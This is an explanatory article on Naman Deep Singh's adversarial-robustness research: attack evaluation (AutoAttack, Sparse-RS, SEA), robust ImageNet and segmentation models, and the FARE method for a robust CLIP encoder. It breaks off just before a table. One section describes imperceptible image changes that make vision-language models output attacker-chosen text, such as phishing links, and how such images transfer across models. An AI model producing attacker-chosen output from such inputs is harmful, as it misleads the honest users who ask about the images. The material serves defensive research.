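# Naman Deep Singh's work on adversarially robust vision and vision-language models

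## Who Naman Deep Singh is and how robustness is measured

Naman Deep Singh is a machine learning researcher who works on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to mislead it. Most of Singh's papers come out of Matthias Hein's machine learning group at the University of Tübingen in Germany, and the most frequent co-authors are Hein, Francesco Croce and Christian Schlarmann. The aim, according to the University of Tübingen's profile *Naman-Deep Singh*, online by November 2024, is to make large-scale machine learning models "safe and robust", including classifiers, segmentation models (which label every pixel of an image) and vision-language models. Beyond that short profile, the public record of Singh's thinking on safety consists almost entirely of co-authored papers.

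Singh took a master's degree in machine learning at the University of Tübingen and stayed in Matthias Hein's group for a doctoral position, according to the group's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*. As of August 2026, that page did not list Singh among former members. Croce left the group in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland.

Much of the work since 2024 concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Training on pairs of images and captions brings the embeddings of matching pairs close together in a shared space. A user can then classify an image by embedding it and a short description of each class, and picking the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no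 training on those classes. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, attribute this ability to training on web-scale image-text pairs. Large vision-language models (LVLMs) such as LLaVA connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions about the image. A weakness in the encoder therefore affects every system that uses it. For this reason, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made only the encoder more robust, using a method called FARE.

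The computer science bibliography dblp, in its page *Naman D. Singh*, last updated in October 2025, has nine papers that Singh wrote with Hein:

- Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), *Sparse-RS*, on attacks that alter few pixels: third of five authors
- Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*: first of three
- Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, retitled for publication in 2024: second of three
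- Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), on the robust CLIP image encoder: second of four
- Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), *Perturb and Recover*, on removing backdoors from CLIP: first of three
- Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), on CLIP as a measure of image similarity: third of four
- Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*: second of three
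- Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), *Robustness in Both Domains*, on CLIP's text encoder: third of six
- Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), *Unlearning That Lasts*, on making language models forget: first of four

The group's two best-known tools for measuring robustness are AutoAttack and RobustBench, neither of which Singh co-authored. The University of Tübingen presents AutoAttack as the group's paper and RobustBench as a benchmark the group helps maintain.

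### Perturbations, threat models and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make, defines what counts as small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this set as all valid images within a distance ε, the radius, of the original. Which images fall within the radius depends on the distance used. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares.

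Models usually take images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, as colour inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 may shift every value by up to about 0.0157. Shifting them all by that much produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,361. Common test radii on ImageNet are 2 for ℓ2 (Croce and Hein used 3) and 75 for ℓ1, so this perturbation lies far outside both. An attacker with an ℓ1 radius of 75 can instead change 75 values all the way from 0 to 1, each by about 64 times the ℓ∞ limit, and leave the rest unchanged. Neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ1 set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a model that withstands faint noise across the whole picture may still fail on a few bright dots.

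Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried. The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues formulated in 2018 as a game between the model's weights θ and the perturbation δ:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the ordinary training problem, to find weights that keep the average loss low, except that the average now runs over attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation, usually projected gradient descent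 (PGD). For an ℓ∞ threat model it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the radius around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, which tells whether raising or lowering that value makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back: clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or out of the valid colour range.
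5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of iterations.

With a radius of 4/255, a pixel value of 100 can change to anything from 96 to 104. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten iterations per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training. This training also lowers clean accuracy. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy.

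### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

For years, researchers published defences that others soon broke. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is bad, and the two look the same in a results table. Croce and Hein trace many failures to PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the attack gets stuck if that size is poorly chosen. Its loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running many iterations is weak evidence of a thorough search.

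Masked gradients are a worse problem, because more computation does not fix them. Croce and Hein showed this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its raw class scores, called logits, were so large that it put almost all probability on one class. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then rounded to zero at almost every input value, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the unscaled model, an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. A wider set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

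That wider set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of a new algorithm, Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the gap between the correct class's logit and a target class's logit, divided by the spread among the top logits so that rescaling the logits has no effect, and tries nine target classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients by trying random square-shaped changes and keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

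Croce and Hein ran this on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, another from 31.4% to zero. Mądry's adversarially trained model lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The remaining model scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which came from a PGD test with 180 restarts that required far more computation. Robust accuracy was also lower than published in all nine evaluations of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them. This is strong evidence that researchers had been overestimating the robustness of their defences, and the small drop for plain adversarial training helps to explain why the Tübingen group kept building on it.

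### A common leaderboard, and what a fixed test misses

RobustBench turned the test into a public ranking. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it at NeurIPS 2021 with more than 120 evaluations and over 80 downloadable models. The ranking is open only to classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Entrants must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without a shared model can be listed temporarily, marked as unverified.

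The robust accuracy on the leaderboard is an upper bound, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations. Computing the true value would require checking every permitted perturbation, which is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack itself had overestimated the robustness of a model by Xiao and colleagues, whose paper had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack gave 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced that to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever its gradient-free part finds noticeably more harmful perturbations than its gradient-based parts, since that pattern suggests masked gradients.

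In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. Nearly all thirteen had already faced what their authors considered adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that many wrong robustness figures had passed well-meant evaluations and expert review.

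One of their targets was the same defence by Xiao and colleagues. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that a tiny change in the input switches different neurons on and the loss jumps between plateaus. The gradient at a point then describes only the plateau around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step, which smooths the jumps away. After 100 steps an adversarially trained network with a claimed accuracy of 50.0% was down to 0.16%. (This may not be the network on which RobustBench recorded 7.40%, so the two figures are not a clean comparison.)

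They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This only partly conflicts with the case for AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein propose as a minimum test that any new defence should pass. The RobustBench team also asks outsiders to submit stronger attacks and lists the lower robust accuracy when one succeeds. The benchmark's entry rules exclude many of the defences on which a fixed test is least reliable, though Xiao's model shows that they miss some. AutoAttack's figures have been far more reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are well behaved. Still, robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

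### Sparse-RS, Singh's first paper with the group

The RobustBench leaderboards cover ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations and common image corruptions. They leave out attacks that change a small part of the image by any amount. Sparse-RS, released as a preprint in June 2020 and published at AAAI in 2022, deals with these attacks, covering scattered pixels, square patches and thin frames around the border. The attacker sees the model's class scores but not its weights or gradients.

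The attack uses random search. To change 50 pixels, it picks 50 at random and randomly sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of them for other pixels with new random colours, queries the model, and keeps the swap only if the correct class's lead over the runner-up has shrunk. The share of pixels swapped falls as the search goes on. Gradient methods work poorly here because the choice of which pixels to change is discrete, whereas random search only needs to generate valid candidates.

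Croce and colleagues also partly explain why such a blind procedure needs few queries. They prove that, for a linear model with d yes-or-no inputs, finding k of the m most useful inputs takes fewer than (d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k) queries on average. With d = 150,528, finding k = 50 inputs from the more useful half takes fewer than 600 queries on average, while estimating every weight first would take on the order of 150,000. Real networks are not linear, so the bound is only a rough guide to them.

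Without access to gradients, the attack raised the error of two standard classifiers to 98.2% and 95.8% within 10,000 queries by changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each ImageNet image, about 0.1%. The best competing attack with full gradient access reached 87.0% and 81.2%, a gap that reflects the weakness of older sparse attacks as much as that of the models. With 150 pixels, the gradient-free attack fooled the first classifier on every image it had originally classified correctly, using at most 25 queries for half of them. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, it succeeded on 87.8% and 79.5% of images, well ahead of other attacks without gradient access but behind a gradient-based patch attack, which reached 98.3% and 82.2%.

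The paper also supports the calculation about the 75 bright dots. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues attacked two models, one adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations and the other against ℓ1 perturbations. Changing 24 pixels raised their errors to 85.7% and 81.0%, respectively. When the attacker could change only 24 single colour values, a budget closer to the one used to train the ℓ1 model, the error was 63.4% for the ℓ2 model and 38.3% for the ℓ1 model.

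## 2023 to 2024: robust image classifiers and segmentation models

Until 2023, most research on adversarial training used CIFAR-10, a small dataset, and variants of ResNet, an older convolutional network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers (ViTs) cut it into patches and combine information from all of them through an operation called attention. Transformers do well on ImageNet but hardly work on CIFAR-10, so experiments on CIFAR-10 could not show which kind of network resists attacks better.

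*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that the ViTs it tested combined clean and robust accuracy better than the convolutional networks did, even when the convolutional networks were pretrained on far larger datasets. Still, the accuracy of one small ViT fell from 77.6% to 1.0% as the attack radius grew. In the same year, Yutong Bai and colleagues argued that ViTs and ResNets of similar size reach similar robustness if both get the same adversarial training.

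Singh and Croce were equal first authors of *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, a 2023 paper with Hein at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The three researchers adversarially trained a ViT and a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that modernises ResNet. They trained the models only against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, using two attack steps per batch, but also tested them against ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 and ℓ1 attacks of radius 75.

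### The stem and the training recipe

The stem is the first part of a network, which turns pixels into the features that later layers use. A ViT has a patch stem, which divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each square separately. ConvNeXt does the same with squares of 4 × 4 pixels. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually, using small filters whose fields of view overlap. For ConvNeXt, Singh and colleagues designed a convolutional stem with two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each layer halving the width and height. For the ViT, they used an existing design that halves them four times. With the new stem, the smallest ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-T, still has 28.6 million parameters and needs only about 2% more computation.

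They first trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) from random weights. With the new stem, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy rose only slightly against ℓ∞ attacks, from 37.1% to 37.6%, but much more against ℓ2 attacks (28.9% to 40.2%) and ℓ1 attacks (8.8% to 18.6%). The ℓ1 gain was even larger, from 4.0% to 23.8%, for a hybrid that processes 16 × 16 patches as a ViT does but uses convolutions instead of attention.

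The rest of the improvement came from training. Adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to optimise, and whole runs can fail, so Singh and colleagues started from networks that already classified unaltered ImageNet images well. They could download such networks with patch stems, but none existed with convolutional stems, so for those they copied the other layers, gave the stem random weights and trained the whole network normally for 100 epochs.

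Starting from a normally trained network let Singh and colleagues use heavy data augmentation from the first epoch. This means altering the training images strongly, for example by blending two of them or pasting part of one into another. Earlier groups had reported that heavy augmentation made adversarial training collapse for ViTs and diverge for ConvNeXts, and Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they started a ConvNeXt from random weights. Finally, they extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, in per cent, as each change is added to the previous ones. Each cell gives the result for the patch stem first and the convolutional stem second.

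| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 64.0 / 64.2 | 37.1 / 37.6 | 28.9 / 40.2 | 8.8 / 18.6 |
| Normally trained start | 69.4 / 69.1 | 41.6 / 42.2 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 18.9 / 19.7 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 69.1 | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.1 / 47.8 | 14.9 / 24.6 |
| 300 epochs | 72.4 / 72.7 | 48.6 / 49.5 | 38.0 / 48.4 | 14.9 / 24.5 |

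The training recipe accounts for nearly all of the ℓ∞ gain, while the stem matters mainly for unseen attacks. The stem's effect also depends on the recipe. When training started from a normally trained model, the two stems performed almost equally. Adding heavy augmentation widened the gap again, because it made the patch-stem model less robust to unseen attacks and the other model more robust. The effect also varies with model size. For ConvNeXt-B, a model about three times as large, the new stem raised robustness by only 1.5 points against ℓ2 attacks and 1.1 points against ℓ1 attacks after 50 epochs. For the large ViT-B, it lowered ℓ1 robustness from 33.1% to 31.2%.

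Singh and colleagues call the reason the convolutional stem helps an interesting open question. They found the same pattern in reverse when they replaced the convolutional stem of InternImage, a recent network, with a patch stem. The network kept its ℓ∞ robustness but lost robustness to the unseen attacks.

### Comparison with other ImageNet models

The best earlier small model, a ConvNeXt-T from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022), had 44.4% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, trained against three-step attacks, reached 50.2% with the same number of parameters, and the two-step version in the table reached 49.5%. The improvement probably didn't come simply from using stronger attacks in training. The earlier model was trained against one-step attacks, and in a control experiment with 50 epochs of training, the new ConvNeXt-T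 reached 46.4% with one-step attacks and 47.5% with two-step attacks.

Singh and colleagues also argue that their 50-epoch models take less compute to train than competing models. A two-step epoch takes three passes through the network and a one-step epoch takes two, so their 50 two-step epochs take 150 passes, against 220 for the earlier ConvNeXt-T's 110 one-step epochs. Including the 100 epochs of normal training for the new stem brings their total to 250, which removes the saving but doesn't affect the gain in robustness.

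Among large models, their ConvNeXt-B reached 56.28%, up from 53.5% for the previous best, a ViT-B. Liu and colleagues, working at the same time, got 56.16% from a Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The difference is six images on a test set of 5,000. The ConvNeXt-B did better than the Swin-B against ℓ2 attacks (49.4% vs. 47.9%) and slightly worse against ℓ1 attacks (23.6% vs. 23.9%).

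Singh and colleagues see no clear winner between ViTs and ConvNeXts. Their best ViT-B had 54.7% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 1.5 points below the ConvNeXt-B with the same training. But the ViT-B was more robust to attack types not used in training, with 56.3% compared with 49.1% for ℓ2 and 32.1% compared with 23.3% for ℓ1. This is a reason to prefer the transformer when the attacker's threat model is hard to predict.

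Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side raised the ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3% without retraining. This was surprising because a larger image gives the attacker about 30% more values to change, each by up to 4/255. Training for another 25 epochs at a radius of 8/255 gave 33.2% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier model.

### Where the 2023 figures stand now

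Croce and colleagues publish a list of downloadable ImageNet models with RobustBench. At radius 4/255, a large Swin transformer trained with the method from *MIMIR* (2023) ranks first with 59.68%. In this method, the network first learns to reconstruct partly hidden images under attack, with a penalty on how much information its internal representation contains about the attacked input. Liu's large Swin is second with 59.56%. Singh's largest ConvNeXt with the new stem is seventh with 57.70%, about two points behind first place. The ConvNeXt-B is ninth with 56.14%, and the ConvNeXt-T is sixteenth with 49.46%.

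This closeness may reflect gaps in the list more than the limits of what is possible. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench in July 2026, the benchmark's newest entry dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) had extended adversarial training to giant models and web-scale data and set a record for AutoAttack robustness on ImageNet, but its models are missing from the list. Singh's models are now best seen as strong for models of their size trained only on ImageNet.

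Bunzel also gives a different leader, a sparsified Swin called MeanSparse, with 62.12% robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks the same model third with 58.92%, probably because Bunzel uses AutoAttack results while RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. If so, a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of what had seemed the most robust ImageNet model by about three points.

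Across the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined, the average loss of clean accuracy was 8.5 points relative to the same architecture with normal training. Singh's ConvNeXt-B, at 75.9% clean accuracy, does slightly worse on unaltered images than the undefended ResNet-50 in RobustBench's list, at 76.5%. (Bunzel credits Singh's model with a gap of only 1.02 points to the median standard model, but this looks like a slip. The figure fits the 81.48% clean accuracy of another entry, MixedNUTS.)

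### Why segmentation needs its own attacks

A robust ImageNet classifier can also serve as the backbone, or main feature extractor, of a model for another task. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) applied this idea to segmentation in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024 with Croce and Singh as equal first authors. Before training robust models, they needed a reliable test, because attacking a segmentation model is much harder than attacking a classifier. The attacker has to change the predictions for 100,000 pixels or more with one perturbation.

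The obvious method is to run PGD on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, summed over all pixels, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to a pixel's correct class. Each pixel pulls on the shared perturbation through its gradient g, taken with respect to the pixel's class scores. With K classes, its size obeys

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

Both bounds grow as p_y falls. The squared gradient is at most 0.11 for a pixel that the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence, and at least 1 for a pixel that is already completely wrong. The attack therefore mostly makes wrong pixels more wrong, and the pixels it still has to flip have little influence.

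Croce and colleagues propose three losses that avoid this.

- **Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This measures the distance between the model's class probabilities p and the correct answer e_y, which puts all probability on class y. It is the average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(e_y ‖ m), where m is the midpoint of p and e_y, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The loss has a maximum, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p_y approaches zero, so pixels drop out by themselves once they are badly wrong. In an attack on a classifier this would be a defect, since the attack could not get started on a confident mistake.
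- **Masked cross-entropy.** This is the ordinary loss, but it counts only pixels that the model still classifies correctly. The cut-off is abrupt, so a flipped pixel can flip back while the attack ignores it, and the attack may oscillate.
- **Balanced masked cross-entropy.** This also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

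The balanced version targets mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual score in segmentation. For a class s, let TP be the pixels that the model correctly assigns to s, FP those it wrongly assigns to s, and FN those of class s that it misses. Then

IoU_s = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN) = TP / N_s

where N_s is the number of pixels that truly belong to class s. The mIoU averages this over all classes. An attacker can't optimise it one image at a time, because the counts run over the whole test set. Leaving out FP gives an upper bound, the average accuracy per class, and this splits into a separate sum for each image in which every correct pixel of class s has weight 1/N_s. An attack that pushes the bound down forces the true mIoU down with it.

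The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs a separate attack with each of the three losses for 300 iterations. Each attack starts with twice the permitted radius, then reduces it to one and a half times and finally to the permitted radius, because searches at a constant radius tended to get stuck. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image. For mIoU, it starts with the results of the best single attack and swaps in another attack's result for an image whenever that lowers the overall mIoU, until no swap helps. The losses complement each other, as the balanced one gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 test settings, while the plain masked one gave the lowest pixel accuracy in 11.

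### What SEA revealed about earlier models and attacks

DDC-AT, an earlier adversarially trained model, labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on unaltered images from Pascal-VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs. At a radius of 2/255, SEA reduced this to 0.2%. The older attacks SegPGD and CosPGD had reduced it to 3.9% and 7.1%, so they already exposed most of the model's weakness.

SegPGD's weakness was clearer on a robust model that Croce and colleagues trained themselves. At a perturbation radius of 12/255, three times the radius used in training, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correctly classified, while SEA left only 28.1%. At 4/255, the two attacks were nearly equal, leaving 88.7% and 88.6%.

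More than half of that 17-point gap came from the search procedure rather than the loss. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) reran SegPGD on the same model with SEA's optimiser and shrinking radius, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. SEA's total budget was also three times as large, though its masked loss alone lowered accuracy to 31.5% within 300 iterations.

Matyasko and colleagues then improved on SEA's individual losses. Their attack multiplies a pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p_y^(1 − q). Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary loss, and lower values give more weight to pixels the model still classifies correctly with high confidence. No fixed q worked best everywhere, so the attack raises q from −2 to 1 as it runs. It ranked first on average over 21 settings on both pixel accuracy and mIoU, but the margins on robust models were small. At a perturbation size of 12/255 on the same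 Pascal-VOC model, it left 30.7% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5% for masked cross-entropy.

SEA has no gradient-free component like AutoAttack's Square Attack, because no efficient one existed for segmentation, so it may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients. Croce and colleagues consider this a minor problem for adversarially trained models.

### PIR-AT: starting from a robust backbone

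Segmentation models usually start from a backbone trained normally on ImageNet, but adversarial training from that starting point can fail completely. On Pascal-VOC, a UPerNet segmentation model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, trained for 50 epochs against two-step attacks, kept 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255. Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training (PIR-AT) changes only the backbone's starting weights, taking them from an ImageNet classifier that is already robust. The same training then gave 86.7%. Training from the normal backbone for six times as many epochs gave 86.5%, which is the basis for the claim that PIR-AT needs up to six times less training.

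Stronger training attacks raised the figures further. With five steps and 50 epochs, the PIR-AT model kept 71.7% pixel accuracy at 8/255, against 65.3% from a normal backbone. After 300 epochs the normal backbone caught up, at 71.5%. PIR-AT is thus mainly a way to save time on Pascal-VOC. It also moves part of the cost elsewhere, since somebody has to train the robust classifier first, although RobustBench offers many for download. (The new attack losses were no help in training: Croce and colleagues tried them and found no improvement over cross-entropy.)

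On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the five-step PIR-AT model reached 55.5% pixel accuracy at 4/255, compared with 52.2% for a model trained for the same 128 epochs from a normal backbone. These were the first robust models for ADE20K, as far as Croce and colleagues knew. Training with PIR-AT for only 32 epochs gave 56.2% pixel accuracy but a lower mIoU than the 128-epoch run (13.7% instead of 17.2%).

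On unaltered Pascal-VOC images, the PIR-AT model was only slightly less accurate than a normally trained one, labelling 92.7% of pixels correctly compared with 93.4%. However, pixel accuracy overstates the robust model's performance because large regions such as background dominate the measure. Under attacks of size 8/255, the model's mIoU fell from 75.2% to 34.6%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which collects published results on the reliability of segmentation models, includes these figures and concludes that such models still fall significantly short of being reliable under attack.

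The PIR-AT figures have held up under newer attacks. Matyasko and colleagues combined several fixed values of q into an ensemble and tested it on two of the models, one per dataset. It lowered pixel accuracy at most 0.9 points further than SEA did, a difference that random starting points could explain, and SEA's mIoU was the same or lower in five of the six settings.

It is less clear whether anyone has trained a better model. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) introduces the EroSeg attack and uses it for adversarial training on Pascal-VOC and Cityscapes street scenes. The attack reduced mIoU to below 3% within ten iterations at 8/255. The paper's comparison includes PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD but not SEA, and its models use older ResNet-50 backbones, so the results can't be compared with those of PIR-AT.

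## 2024: a robust CLIP image encoder for vision-language models

PIR-AT reduced the compute needed to train robust segmentation models, but each new model still needed its own adversarial training. *Robust CLIP*, a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICML with Christian Schlarmann and Singh as equal first authors, aimed to remove that step. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues adversarially trained only CLIP's image encoder, then put it into already trained vision-language models without changing any other part.

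Their safety argument starts with the CLIP image encoder ViT-L/14, which LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use with its weights frozen during training. The two have different language models and connect them to images in different ways, but an image altered to mislead one also tends to mislead the other. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this with CIDEr, a caption score that rewards agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. OpenFlamingo scored 79.7 on unaltered COCO photographs but 8.3 on photographs altered at 4/255 to mislead LLaVA. LLaVA fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on photographs altered to mislead OpenFlamingo.

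The attacker here is a stranger who posts an altered picture online to target honest users, whereas in a jailbreak the users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Someone downloads the picture, asks an assistant about it and gets a link to a phishing site or a false claim about vaccines, though the picture looks normal. Christian Schlarmann and Hein had shown in 2023 that imperceptible changes to an image could make LVLMs output exact text chosen by an attacker. If many models share a vulnerable encoder, one such picture can harm the users of all of them, and repairing the encoder can protect them. Schlarmann and colleagues infer that attackers could reach even closed models this way, but they tested transfer only between these two open models.

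### TeCoA and its two faults

A method for making CLIP's image encoder robust already existed. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It treats CLIP as a classifier of ImageNet pictures and applies ordinary adversarial training. Let φ(z) be the embedding of an attacked image z, ψ(t_k) the embedding of the text "A photo of" followed by the name of class k, and y the correct class. The loss is

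L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

The cosine depends on the angle between two vectors, so the loss falls as the image embedding turns towards the text embedding for the correct class and away from the other text embeddings.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that these texts cover only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embedding in any way that keeps those classes apart, even if this blurs distinctions that ImageNet doesn't contain. On a dataset of car models, CLIP classified 77.9% of unaltered images correctly before TeCoA training at a radius of 4/255 and 37.9% afterward.

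The cosine also ignores a vector's length. Suppose an image has the embedding (3, 4) and a text has the embedding (1, 0), so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If training doubles the image's embedding to (6, 8), the cosine is still 6/10 = 0.6, and TeCoA's loss stays the same. But LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors without rescaling them to a standard length, so the language model would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. Retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could fix this, but it would have to be done separately for every LVLM.

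### FARE: keeping the embedding in place

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses the original encoder, φ_Org, as its teacher:

L_FARE(φ, x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖₂²

For each training image x, the inner step uses ten iterations of PGD to look for the permitted image z whose embedding under the new encoder is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of x. The outer step changes the new encoder's weights to shrink that distance. Because z can be x itself, a small loss also means that the new encoder embeds unaltered images much as the original did, so it can replace the original encoder in an already trained LVLM.

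In the doubling example, FARE's loss would be at least 25, the squared distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8). The method needs no labels or texts, so it could use any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

They also prove that a small change in the embedding can cause only a small change in zero-shot classification scores. With φ_FT as the fine-tuned encoder, the following holds for any image x and text t:

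|cos(φ_FT(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_Org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_Org(x)‖₂, 2/‖φ_FT(x)‖₂) · ‖φ_FT(x) − φ_Org(x)‖₂

For example, if the original embedding has length 5 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.25, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2/5 × 0.25 = 0.1. The proof rescales both image embeddings to length one. The two cosines can't differ by more than the distance between the rescaled vectors, and the triangle inequality bounds that distance by the right-hand side.

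The theorem explains the choice of loss, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Training never brings the distance to zero, and a small change in cosine similarity can still change the predicted label when two classes have nearly equal scores. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to LVLMs. FARE's loss uses only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, while LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the encoder's output for every patch, so the evidence for FARE in LVLMs is experimental. Including all the patches in the loss took more memory and didn't improve the results.

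FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Each image requires ten attack steps and one training step per epoch, for a total of about 28 million passes through the encoder. CLIP's original training took 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes, so FARE adds about 0.2% to that total.

### What the encoder protects and what it costs

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with each method at two radii, 2/255 and 4/255, naming them FARE² and FARE⁴, and TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, attacking 500 images from each dataset. They ran attacks that need little compute first, then used more demanding ones only on the images where those failed. On OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴, this sequence of attacks lowered the caption score at 4/255 to 21.7, while an earlier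 attack by Christian Schlarmann and Hein left it at 55.6 and took nearly eight times as long.

The table also gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the score on POPE. This benchmark tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture, so a low score means that the model often reports objects that aren't there or misses ones that are.

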